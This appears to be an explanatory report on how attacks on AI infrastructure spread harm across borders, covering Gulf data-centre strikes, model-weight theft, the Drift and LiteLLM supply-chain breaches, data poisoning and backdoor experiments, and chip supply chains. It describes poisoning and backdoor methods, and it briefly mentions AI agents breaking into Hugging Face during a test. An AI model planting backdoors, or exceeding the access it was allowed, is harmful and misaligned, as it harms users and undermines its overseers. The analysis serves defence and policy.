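If a company copies data at once, it confirms each change to the user only after a second site has also stored it, so destroying the first site doesn't erase any confirmed change. Users wait longer for confirmation when the second site is farther away. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip takes at least a thousandth of a second to a zone 100 kilometres away and at least a twentieth of a second to a site 5,000 kilometres away. If changes to one account have to happen one after another, the account can take at most 1,000 changes a second with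 the nearer copy and 20 with the farther one. The lower limit would affect a stock exchange but not most shops.

A company can confirm a change to a customer's data immediately and copy it to a second site later, perhaps within seconds or perhaps overnight. Users don't have to wait for the copy, but any changes not yet copied are lost if the first site burns down.

Suppose a payment company records ten payments a second, and an attack destroys its main site at 15:40. Its second site is far enough away to survive.

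| How the company copies | Newest payment at the second site | Payments lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At once | 15:40 | 0 |
| Continuously, ten seconds behind | Ten seconds before the attack | 100 |
| Every hour, on the hour | 15:00 | 24,000 |
| Every night at midnight | 00:00 | 564,000 |
| Never | None | All of them, since the company opened |

A company with nightly copies would lose more than half a million payments but would still have its customers' names, balances and history up to midnight. It could rebuild many of the missing payments from receipts and other banks' records. The table shows a big increase in losses between the last two rows, which a cheap nightly copy would avoid.

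The table assumes that the second site survives. A company that immediately copied all its data to the next zone would lose nothing if one zone failed, but could lose everything if both did. Copies in two different regions may not be enough either. The Emirati and Bahraini regions were an obvious pair for a business that wanted a backup nearby, and the same war damaged both. If a business kept one copy in Bahrain and the other in the Emirati zone that Amazon gave up on, both are gone.

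Customers therefore commonly copy data immediately to a nearby zone, in case of accidents, and later to a distant region, in case of disasters. Older backups are also worth keeping. If an intruder wipes a database, a system that copies every change immediately will wipe the second copy too, and the data can be restored only from a backup made before the breach.

Backups can also expire while staff are busy dealing with an outage. Companies usually set them to be deleted after a certain time to save money, assuming that newer ones will replace them. If the main database has stopped, no new backups are made, and the last good copy may still be deleted on schedule. MongoDB repeatedly reminded customers in the Emirates that they could extend the expiry dates.

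Finally, moving data takes time. Copying 100 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over nine days if nothing interrupts the transfer. In the Emirates in early March, transfers were failing at a high rate.

### When the law keeps data at home

Data residency rules may have prevented some banks, hospitals and public bodies from moving their data abroad, even if they had the time and the network connection to do it. Governments have understandable reasons for adopting such rules, such as keeping medical records out of reach of foreign courts and intelligence services, and ensuring that their own inspectors can examine a bank's records.

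Whether a bank can keep working after an attack may depend on how the rule is worded. If the rule requires a copy at home, the bank is allowed to keep another abroad and can work from that one. If the rule forbids any copy abroad, every copy is in the same country, and in a country as small as Bahrain, all of them are within range of the same attack. Some rules permit transfers only to approved countries or with the customer's consent. A company and members of parliament may also disagree about what a rule permits, as they did in Kazakhstan over Yandex's servers.

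A bank under a strict rule could have prepared by keeping a second copy of its data on its own servers or with another cloud company in the country. Amazon has one region in each of the two countries, so its customers could not move to another Amazon region without crossing a border. The bank could also have stored an encrypted copy abroad and kept the key at home, if its regulator did not count encrypted data as having left the country. A data embassy, a site abroad that remains under the home country's law, is a more formal version of the same idea.

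Without such preparations, the bank needs its regulator to waive the rule quickly. In Bahrain, the drone damaged the first site at the beginning of March, and by 26 March customers could not change their databases. A bank with 100 terabytes of data and the connection described above would have had to start copying by about 17 March to finish before then. A waiver in April would have been useless, because by then the bank could no longer move or restore anything held only in Bahrain.

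Amazon and MongoDB both told customers to choose a new region "as appropriate for your latency and data residency requirements" (latency is the delay that distance causes), which left customers to work out what the law allowed. Neither company mentioned a waiver from an Emirati or Bahraini regulator. This is weak evidence about what regulators did, since a central bank would normally write directly to the banks it supervises. In September Amazon said that it had notified the authorities in the Emirates and was working with them, but did not say whether they had relaxed any rules.

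Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026) told customers to restore their systems from remote backups in other regions, ideally in Europe. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Access* (2026), a notice to users of the company's network security service, recommended Europe or India. This advice was technically sensible, but a hospital under a strict residency rule could not simply follow it. Amazon said that most customers had moved, but it has not identified those that did not. They could well include a disproportionate number of banks and public bodies, which are the most likely to face such rules. If so, a count of customers would understate the harm.

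### Losses outside the two countries

There is much less evidence of losses outside the Emirates and Bahrain than of losses outside Russia in the Yandex case. Amazon's statement of 2 March listed faults only in the two Gulf regions. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes "widespread regional and global disruptions", but the detailed incident notices from Amazon and MongoDB suggest a more local event. The two cases probably differ because Yandex ran taxis in several countries from one shared back end in Russia, whereas Amazon's customers had chosen Gulf sites largely to serve people nearby.

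The clearest loss abroad is to Amazon in the United States, which has to pay to replace buildings and equipment and has lost income from the two regions. Amazon has not published a figure, but the amount must be small for a company of its size. Haranas reports that Amazon's cloud business had revenue of $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the strikes, which put it on course for a record year. Staff at MongoDB, Kong, Red Hat and Palo Alto Networks, which are also American, had to help customers move. Kong's staff also had to rebuild part of a service, and some of the four companies may have lost business.

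Foreign businesses that used the Gulf regions may also have been affected. A Kuwaiti or Pakistani company might have hosted its website in the Emirates to be close to its users, and its losses would fully count as spillovers. So would the losses of a family in India if a relative in Dubai could not send them money because a payment app had failed. Such cases are plausible, and there may have been many, but neither Amazon nor MongoDB broke down the affected customers by country.

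Businesses in the regions that took on the displaced work, say in Mumbai or Frankfurt, may also have found it slower or more expensive to expand. Amazon has not said how much work went where. Two of its regions are a small part of its worldwide business, so any shortage of ordinary servers was probably mild and brief. AI work would have been harder to place. Justin Copie, who runs a company that sells Amazon's cloud services, told Haranas in September that people do not realise how scarce inference capacity is.

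Customers who moved their data to distant servers also have slower service for as long as it stays there, and the delay affects users inside the Emirates. A request from Dubai to a server 5,000 kilometres away takes at least a twentieth of a second longer than one to a server in the city, so a page that makes ten such requests in a row takes at least half a second longer to load.

Gulf customers who moved their data abroad now depend on the countries that host it. Before March, a strike on a data centre in Europe would have had little effect on an Emirati company that kept everything at home. If the company has since moved to Europe without keeping a working copy elsewhere, the same strike would stop its services. Moving kept customers safe when Iran said it had hit the Bahraini site again in July, but it also left them more exposed to attacks, accidents and court orders in their new host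 countries.

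## What crosses borders when models, data or code are stolen or altered?

Amazon's customers in the Gulf lost data because an attack destroyed the only copy. Theft instead leaves an extra copy with the thief, and nobody can make them return it or prove that they have deleted it.

The strikes on Yandex stopped taxis only in countries where people used Yandex. A thief, however, can use a stolen file against anyone, or sell it to a buyer who will. The owner may not learn of the theft until weeks later, and may then discover its extent only in stages.

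What the owner can still do depends on what the thief took:

| Stolen item | What the owner can do | How long the copy stays useful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access key or password | Cancel it and issue a new one | Until the owner cancels it |
| Names, email addresses, phone numbers | Warn the people concerned | Years, until the details change |
| Medical records | Warn the people concerned | Often a lifetime |
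| Model weights | Release a better model | Months as a competitive lead, much longer for misuse |

Only the first row offers a complete remedy, and only if the owner acts before the thief uses the key.

### What a thief can do with model weights

Weights are worth stealing because they let a thief skip the expensive work of making a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND said that to run a stolen model, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations), which the weights may reveal.

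RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A token is a fragment of a word, and four tokens make about three words. At that price, a million dollars pays for at least 200 billion tokens, or about 150 billion words. A million dollars is a little over 1% of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes the developer's supervision. When people use a model through the developer's own service, the developer can refuse dangerous requests, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. An incident at Anthropic shows why that control matters. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a string of characters that lets software use a service. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable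 models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of receiving an outside tip in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody took the weights. If someone had, cancelling the key would not have stopped the thief from running the model on other machines.

#### Chips, skill and age

The need for computing power restrains small thieves much more than large ones. RAND wrote that the leading models of the time took up terabytes of storage. If a model's weights fill two terabytes, it takes 25 H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold one copy. A government agency or a medium-sized company could easily buy or rent that many. A thief could hardly run a secret rival to ChatGPT, because serving millions of people would take thousands of chips, but a criminal gang or an intelligence service would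 need far fewer to run the model for its own use.

Running a model across dozens of chips at a useful speed also takes experienced engineers. This probably rules out most individuals, but not states or rival developers, which already employ such people.

The advantage of having a stolen model also shrinks as freely available models catch up. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared models on cybersecurity tasks and found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. On these figures, someone who stole a model on its release date would have roughly five months before anyone could get something similar for free. The lead could last longer with the newest models, since AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will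 match more recent jumps in ability.

The age of a stolen model matters most if the thief wants to compete with the developer. A model that can write convincing fraudulent emails in Portuguese will still be able to write them in three years, though their success will depend on how much better banks and their customers have become at spotting them.

Know-how may hold its value longer than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who learns a method that halves the cost of training can use it in every later model, while stolen weights give only one model. Know-how is also harder to guard, because it can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A thief who steals weights may also be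 able to learn some of the know-how from them.

#### Copying a model's abilities without its weights

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it questions and training a weaker model to imitate the answers. This technique, called distillation, is common and usually legitimate. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling its own larger ones, as Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee.

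In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models without permission since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

Some protections for an AI service may increase the risk that people try to steal its model weights. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make theft comparatively more attractive, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

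#### Known leaks

By 2024, RAND counted one leading model, or perhaps two, that had leaked and could not be recalled, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Although these leaks are good evidence that copies are permanent, they show little about harm abroad. The leaked Meta model soon lost its appeal because Meta gave away a better one, Llama 2, only four months later.

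The public record may well be incomplete. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the attacks they knew of by the best-equipped states had never become public. A state that stole a model to help its spies would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Its victims abroad would see only a break-in or a well-written lie, with nothing to connect it to a theft from a data centre in another country.

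### How well companies guard their weights

RAND's study also introduced five security levels, which people in the industry still use as a common scale. Each level describes the attackers that a system can probably stop:

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or taking an easy opportunity |
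| SL3 | Major criminal groups and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can carry out more than 100 of them a year |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies broadly at SL3. *Security*, a specialist's talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, puts most of them between SL2 and SL3. Both are outsiders' estimates, but Anthropic describes its own security similarly. Its announcement says its current standard is meant to protect against "sophisticated non-state attackers", and rud.is notes that its August risk report leaves out sophisticated insiders and states with new, unknown ways in. Anthropic said in that report that no leading developer, itself included, could yet stop such attackers.

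Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic now recommends SL4 for the whole industry. Anthropic's safety roadmap gives the company a deadline of 1 July 2027 for most of a list of security improvements. Until companies reach SL4, their defences are weakest against foreign states, which are also the thieves with the most chips and engineers to use a stolen model.

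One of the simpler defences is to limit how fast data can leave the building. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy two terabytes in about four and a half hours. At a hundredth of that speed, it would take more than 18 days, giving the owner's staff far more time to notice. Ordinary users would notice little difference, because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights.

A developer that puts its weights in a data centre abroad also has to consider the host government. RAND's assessment mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state acting in secret, but it warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services operate at home and can use the power of the state. An American developer with a site in such a country may therefore need better protection there than at an identical site in Texas.

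### One chat product and hundreds of companies

So far, there is much clearer evidence of the theft of ordinary customer data than of the theft of model weights. In August 2025, intruders used access keys from Drift, an AI chat product made by the American company Salesloft, to copy sales records and passwords belonging to many of its business customers. There is no sign that they took an AI model.

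Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Drift needs access to each company's customer records, which many companies keep with Salesforce, a cloud provider. Salesforce issues a token, a digital pass that lets Drift into one company's records without a password each time. Tokens for hundreds of companies were connected to Drift, so anyone who obtained them could read all those companies' records, wherever they were, without breaking into each company separately.

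*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the theft, based on Google's investigation. Between 8 August and at least 18 August, the intruders exported large amounts of data. They then searched it for more credentials, including passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud and to Snowflake, a company that stores business data. Customer records often contain credentials because people paste them into requests for technical help. A company that had never heard of Drift could therefore be at risk if it had sent a password to a supplier that used Drift.

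Software keys are attractive targets for thieves. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) write in *Who Governs the Machine?* that an API key often gives broad access for a long time. They also report that in large organisations, the identities software uses to log in outnumber those of people by more than 80 to 1, so an unused or forgotten key is easy to overlook.

Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. That number includes companies that later found nothing missing, but not the organisations' own customers, whose details were in the records. Google's report did not list the organisations by country, so nobody can calculate the foreign share from what Google published. With so many, though, it would be surprising if all were American.

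On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens, and Salesforce removed the product from its app store. This stopped the copying but also caused a small outage for customers who had done nothing wrong. The thieves kept the records they had already taken. Most were business contact details such as names, phone numbers and job titles, according to ThaiCERT's *Data Leak in Salesloft Drift Traced to GitHub Breach*. One such record does little damage, but a large collection helps a fraudster pose convincingly as a supplier.

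Salesloft at first said that the breach affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. But on 28 August, eight days after the tokens stopped working, Larsen and colleagues advised every Drift customer to treat any key connected to the product as stolen. They had found that the intruders had also read email in a very small number of Google accounts on 9 August. Some customers therefore believed they were safe for more than a week while their other keys may still have worked.

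### How one poisoned release reaches users everywhere

LiteLLM is free software that lets an application send requests to many companies' AI models in the same way. Programmers download it from PyPI, the main public library of Python code. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions there containing code that stole passwords and keys, as Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes.

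Most of the victims downloaded the altered package automatically that day. A modern application depends on dozens or hundreds of such packages, and companies rebuild their applications automatically, often many times a day. Unless a programmer has specified an exact version, the build system downloads the newest one. The attackers therefore needed to change the package in only one place. The victims' own machines then downloaded it through their outer defences and installed it alongside the keys it was designed to steal.

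Exposure depended much more on when people installed the package than on where they were. Noqta's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, citing the developers' own analysis, reports that people were at risk if they installed or upgraded it between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC without specifying an exact version. That was most of the working day in Berlin, late afternoon and evening in Mumbai, and from before four until nine in the morning in San Francisco.

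Halfbuilt reports that LiteLLM gets 97 million downloads a month. At a constant rate, that would be about 700,000 downloads in a period of that length. The number of infected companies must be far lower, since many downloads fetch older versions and one company's machines may download the same package thousands of times. The OECD's incident database describes affected systems "globally" but gives no count by country. The entry is also an AI-written summary, so it is weak evidence of how far the harm spread.

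PyPI blocked the package within a few hours, as Willison (2026) noted the same day in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*. Luck played a large part. According to Trend Micro, people noticed the malicious code because a bug made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. A more careful attacker might have gone undetected for weeks.

Blocking the package protected only people who had not yet downloaded it. Everyone else had to find and delete their copies and replace every key that had been on the affected machines, because an intruder could still use stolen keys after the package was deleted.

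Stolen keys can also let attackers publish more poisoned releases. Datadog Security Labs linked the LiteLLM attack to a campaign that began on 19 March with Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* reports that the attackers obtained the key for publishing LiteLLM through the Trivy breach. On 27 March, three days after the LiteLLM attack, two poisoned versions of another package, Telnyx, appeared.

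#### The breach at Mercor

One company that had installed LiteLLM was Mercor, a San Francisco start-up that recruits people to write and check training material for AI developers. Halfbuilt lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among Mercor's clients. Within ten days of the poisoned release, Mercor confirmed a related security incident.

A hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data and offered it for auction. According to Noqta, the group said the data included candidates' profiles, video interviews and source code. TechInformed reported that Mercor declined to say whether its incident was connected to that claim, or whether anyone had taken customers' or contractors' data.

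Meta suspended its projects with Mercor, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Contractors on those projects presumably lost work during the suspension, so the harm reached any who lived abroad, even if nobody had copied their files. If the group was telling the truth, the harm could last much longer for people whose interviews were in the stolen data, because they can't change their face or voice as they could a password.

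Mercor's position also exposed companies that compete with each other. Rival developers may keep their training methods secret from each other but send the same contractor instructions that reveal them. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) calls this a common-mode risk, meaning that otherwise independent organisations can fail together because they use the same model, data or code. The paper covers critical infrastructure such as power grids, where two operators in different countries may run the same AI assistant even if no cable connects them.

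Model files can spread harm in the same way as code. If someone alters a popular model in a repository such as Hugging Face, which OpenAI's AI agents broke into during a test in July 2026, every later download carries the change. A specialist who knows where to look can usually read the instructions in a poisoned software package, but nobody can tell by reading a model's billions of numbers that a few million have changed for the worse. A user can compare the file with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the original, but this helps only if the original was sound.

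### A model altered during training

Data poisoning means putting harmful examples into a model's training data. The model then contains the fault from the start, so its file still matches the developer's fingerprint. Some poisoned models perform worse at their work. Others have a backdoor, meaning they behave normally until a particular word or situation triggers the harmful behaviour.

In *Digital Deterrence Architecture for the Protection of AI Data Centers*, Al Neyadi (2026) argues that one successful poisoning could affect many applications and countries before anyone notices, because many users share the same models and data. This is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how often it happens or how much it would cost, and the available numbers come from laboratory experiments.

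For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The larger models trained on more text, with the largest using over 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers added documents to the training text that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every model size, but 100 did not work reliably.

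The same 250 documents were enough for both the smallest and the largest model, so training on more text gave no protection. They made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. This was a surprise because many people had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the text. If 250 documents were needed for the smallest model, that would have meant more than 5,000 for the largest.

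The experiment has limits. Gibberish is easy to notice and does little harm, and leading commercial models have far more than 13 billion weights. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas an outsider would have to get them past the developer's filters.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training text with false medical information. The resulting models were more likely to give harmful medical answers but scored as well as clean models on standard tests. A hospital abroad that chose its model by test scores would have no reason to avoid the poisoned one.

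#### Known incidents

The closest public case to a poisoned commercial model involved a much simpler change. In May 2025, according to xAI, someone altered without permission the standing instructions that its chatbot Grok receives before each conversation. Grok then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users in any country could see these answers. The weights had not changed, so xAI could correct the chatbot for everyone by restoring the instructions.

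People spotted the change to Grok quickly because it was conspicuous. A rare fault would be much harder to find. Suppose a model answers 100 million questions a day, and a backdoor makes one answer in a million wrong. That makes 100 bad answers a day, or less than one per country if they are spread evenly over 150 countries. If the model also makes ordinary mistakes in 1% of its answers, those 100 are hidden among a million others. Each country's authorities would see only an occasional error from the backdoor, and only the developer would have enough records to find a pattern.

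The Mercor breach shows that attackers can reach a company that supplies training material. Someone with that access could in principle alter the material as well as copy it. Nothing made public so far suggests that anyone altered any at Mercor, and the attackers' behaviour is consistent with looking for things to sell.

Companies may also know of alterations that they have not announced. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to filings with the American securities regulator and found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of them. Most of those incidents were not breaches, so the figure is weak evidence about poisoning, but it is a reason not to assume that a company that reports no incidents has had none. Anthropic (2026) has proposed that the law treat malicious changes to a large model's weights, like theft of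 the weights, as a critical safety incident.

Once a developer finds a backdoor, it has to work out when the bad material entered and retrain from an earlier version, which for a large model could take weeks or months. Users of its online service get the repaired model as soon as it is ready. But if the developer has also published the weights, other people will have downloaded them, adapted them and built them into products under different names. The developer has no list of those copies. A clinic in another country could keep using a backdoored copy for years without knowing where its software came from.

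## How does damage to one plant or data centre travel through supply chains?

The loss of a chip plant reaches users in many countries through missed deliveries, so it spreads much more slowly than an altered file, which can reach them within hours. The loss can also last much longer, because a plant takes years to build, while a company can correct a file in an afternoon. The best measurements of this kind of loss come from an earthquake and a cyberattack that hit ordinary companies rather than AI facilities.

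### From a design to a data centre

An AI chip usually crosses several borders before anyone uses it:

1. A company designs the chip. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, is American, and so are most of its rivals.
2. A foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, prints the design onto discs of silicon called wafers. For almost all AI chips, this is TSMC in Taiwan. Its most advanced plants use printing machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes, and many of their chemicals come from Japan.
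3. Memory makers, mostly in South Korea, supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy.
4. A packaging plant joins the processor and the memory on a single base. TSMC does much of this work too, mainly in Taiwan.
5. Manufacturers build the packaged chips into servers. Many are Taiwanese companies with factories in Mexico, the United States and elsewhere.
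6. The owner of a data centre installs the servers and connects them to power, cooling and a network.

Each step needs the output of the earlier ones. If a packaging plant closes, processors pile up unpackaged, and server factories in Mexico run out of chips even though the foundry is working normally.

The foundry and memory steps have few suppliers. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC had 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue, Samsung 5.9% and the Chinese company SMIC 5.4%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research company IDC, expected TSMC to have 44% for the year of a more broadly defined market, which includes companies making chips they designed themselves. Both TSMC figures cover simple chips for televisions and cars, so they understate how much AI depends on TSMC.

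SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the same quarter, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment bank Bernstein estimated from Korean export records that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion, as reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). Buyers therefore depend less on one company than they did in 2025, but about as much on South Korea, where SK Hynix and Samsung are both based.

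A company's market share is a poor measure of how much depends on any single building. TSMC makes chips at many plants in Taiwan and some abroad, so losing one would remove only part of its 72.5% market share.

### Why a lost plant is hard to replace

TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way in October 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese account of its quarterly call with investors. On that call, TSMC announced another plant in Taiwan for its 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced. Although it had built many such plants, it expected volume production only in the first half of 2028, at least fourteen months later. TSMC had also finished the building for its second Arizona plant and was installing the machines, but did not expect volume production until the third quarter of 2027. This suggests that if an attack destroyed a plant's machines but left the building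 intact, production could take most of a year to return.

TSMC said on the same call that chipmaking equipment was in short supply (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). The machines might therefore take longer to arrive than they do now, and a company rebuilding a plant would have to wait its turn or persuade other chip makers to give up theirs.

Other plants could take over the work only if they had spare capacity. TrendForce reports that TSMC had none in its 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre lines in the second quarter, and TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027. Its capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year. At that rate, an attack that disabled a plant with 7% of TSMC's capacity would cancel about a year's growth.

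Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips. Both had products on the market with 2-nanometre processes in early 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But a chip designer can't send the same file to another foundry, because each foundry has its own rules for how small and how close together the parts of a circuit can be. Engineers have to redo much of the design, order test chips and fix the faults they find, which commonly takes a year or more.

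Packaging has a similar problem. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that he thought no other company could yet mass-produce packages as large as TSMC's biggest. He has an interest in saying so, but customers who need those packages would have to take the claim seriously.

#### Testing a new supplier

Before a chip company uses another supplier's memory, it tests whether the memory works with its processor at full speed and whether the supplier can make it reliably in large numbers, a process called qualification. TrendForce said in June 2026 that problems with data signals in HBM4, the newest memory from market leader SK Hynix, had delayed its qualification by customers and pushed mass production into the third quarter, according to 권. SK Hynix switched some of the unused capacity to ordinary memory.

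SK Hynix already knew its customers' requirements well. A company that had never supplied them would probably need longer, and after an attack it would be starting when those customers were already running out of chips.

#### Higher prices for everyone

When supply is tight, the loss of a plant also harms buyers who never used it, because the plant's customers start bidding for the supplies those buyers rely on. Memory prices have risen steeply even without an attack. As demand from AI companies grew, memory makers moved capacity from ordinary DRAM to HBM, which left less ordinary DRAM for other buyers (S&P Global, 2026). Revenue from all DRAM, including HBM, was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while the amount shipped had grown by only about 4%, according to Counterpoint figures reported in 凤凰网科技's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Nearly all the increase in revenue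 came from higher prices.

Laptop makers and schools buying computers pay those prices too. If an attack closed a large memory plant under these conditions, buyers in every country would pay still more. Counterpoint expects little relief before the main new plants open in 2028.

The shortage of ordinary memory can also affect AI data centres. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers, each central processor comes with 1.5 terabytes of it, almost three times as much as in the previous generation. A data centre owner may therefore have all the AI chips it ordered but be unable to use them because it lacks memory.

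#### When the law forbids the replacement

Export controls are laws that require a government licence to sell certain goods abroad. In August 2022 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 chip to Russia or China. A week after the October 2026 strikes on Yandex's data centres, the Council on Foreign Relations noted that the company's three supercomputers run on A100s and that Russia can't easily replace them.

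Yandex says the machines survived. Nvidia launched their A100 chips in 2020, but they are still hard for a Russian company to replace, which helps explain why Yandex moved them. An American company could have ordered newer chips and waited for delivery, whereas a Russian company has to either adapt its software to other chips or buy through middlemen, which means paying more, going without the manufacturer's support and risking the loss of the shipment.

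Export controls on one country can also slow recovery in another. If US controls on Russia prevent Yandex from replacing damaged equipment there, its taxi passengers in Almaty, Kazakhstan, may have to wait for the repair too.

Export controls also reduce the number of plants that could replace a damaged one. The Chinese company SMIC is the third-largest foundry, but the Netherlands does not allow ASML to sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. SMIC could take over orders for many simpler chips if a Taiwanese plant closed, but hardly any for the leading AI chips.

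### How one missing part stops a factory

A server factory that has run out of memory chips can't make up for it with extra processors or more staff. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which companies change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is zero, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, so a factory that gets 30% fewer of one part makes 30% fewer products, however many of the other parts it has.

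Stocks delay the loss. Suppose a factory has enough of a part for S weeks, and an attack cuts off a fraction f of its supply for T weeks. If nothing else can replace the part, the factory loses this much production, measured in normal weeks:

lost weeks = f × T − S (or zero, if the result is negative)

A hypothetical factory in Mexico builds 1,000 servers a week, each with one part from a plant in Taiwan. The factory keeps four weeks' stock of the part. An attack closes the plant, and deliveries stop for 20 weeks.

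| Situation | Lost weeks | Servers not built |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No other supplier | 20 − 4 = 16 | 16,000 |
| No other supplier, but eight weeks' stock | 20 − 8 = 12 | 12,000 |
| A second supplier immediately provides 40% | 0.6 × 20 − 4 = 8 | 8,000 |
| The second supplier needs ten weeks of testing first | 10 + 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 12 | 12,000 |
| Deliveries stop for only four weeks | 4 − 4 = 0 | 0 |

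A second supplier halves the loss if the factory tested that supplier before the attack. If testing starts only afterwards, the supplier reduces the loss no more than four extra weeks of stock would have.

A missing part can block sales worth far more than the part. If the part costs $500 and the server sells for $40,000, the $8 million of missing parts in the first row prevents $640 million of sales. The factory loses less than that because it doesn't have to buy the other components for servers it can't build. But part of what it saves is a loss for the companies that make those components, perhaps in Vietnam or Germany.

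Some sales are only delayed. Once deliveries resume, the factory can work overtime to fill the overdue orders, if its suppliers can send extra parts. At 1,100 servers a week, 100 more than usual, it would take 160 weeks to clear a backlog of 16,000.

The 20 weeks also have to cover making and delivering new chips after the repairs. An advanced chip spends about three months going through hundreds of steps in the plant and then needs packaging and shipping, so customers wait months after the plant restarts for the first new chips. Chips that were already past the damaged stage keep arriving for a while after the attack, which hides the problem at first.

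The same formula applies to a data centre, but the values are very different. For example, a business abroad that uses an AI model to inspect its products can't stockpile the model's answers in advance, so S is zero and the loss starts at once. But if another data centre has suitable chips to spare, T may be a few minutes or days. A chip plant's customers may have weeks of stock but face a T of a year or more.

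### American factories after Japan's 2011 earthquake

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck northeastern Japan. Japanese manufacturing output fell by about 15 percentage points within a month and did not return to trend until July. *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2019) found that output also fell at Japanese-owned companies in the United States. The fall was roughly one for one with their imports, so if their imports of parts were 20% below normal, their American output was about 20% below normal too.

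In their 2015 working paper, Boehm and colleagues linked American customs records to company ownership data. Parts from Japan made up almost 22% of Japanese-owned companies' input costs, against 1% for other companies. The researchers compared the Japanese-owned companies with other multinationals in the United States, giving more weight to those of similar size and in similar industries. By June, the average Japanese-owned company was importing $4 million less in parts a month than expected, and its imports did not recover fully until October.

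Output fell without a noticeable delay, so stocks can't have covered much of the gap. For Japanese-owned companies, the researchers estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 between Japanese and other materials, and 0.03 between materials in general and the company's own labour and equipment. Idle American workers and machines could therefore do almost nothing to replace missing parts. Companies that bought Japanese parts but weren't Japanese-owned could switch between materials more easily, with an elasticity of 0.42 to 0.62.

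One weakness is that the researchers used exports to Canada and Mexico to estimate output, because monthly output figures for individual companies did not exist. This assumes that each company exports a steady share of what it makes. The effect on the whole American economy was much smaller than on these companies, with total manufacturing output falling by about one percentage point.

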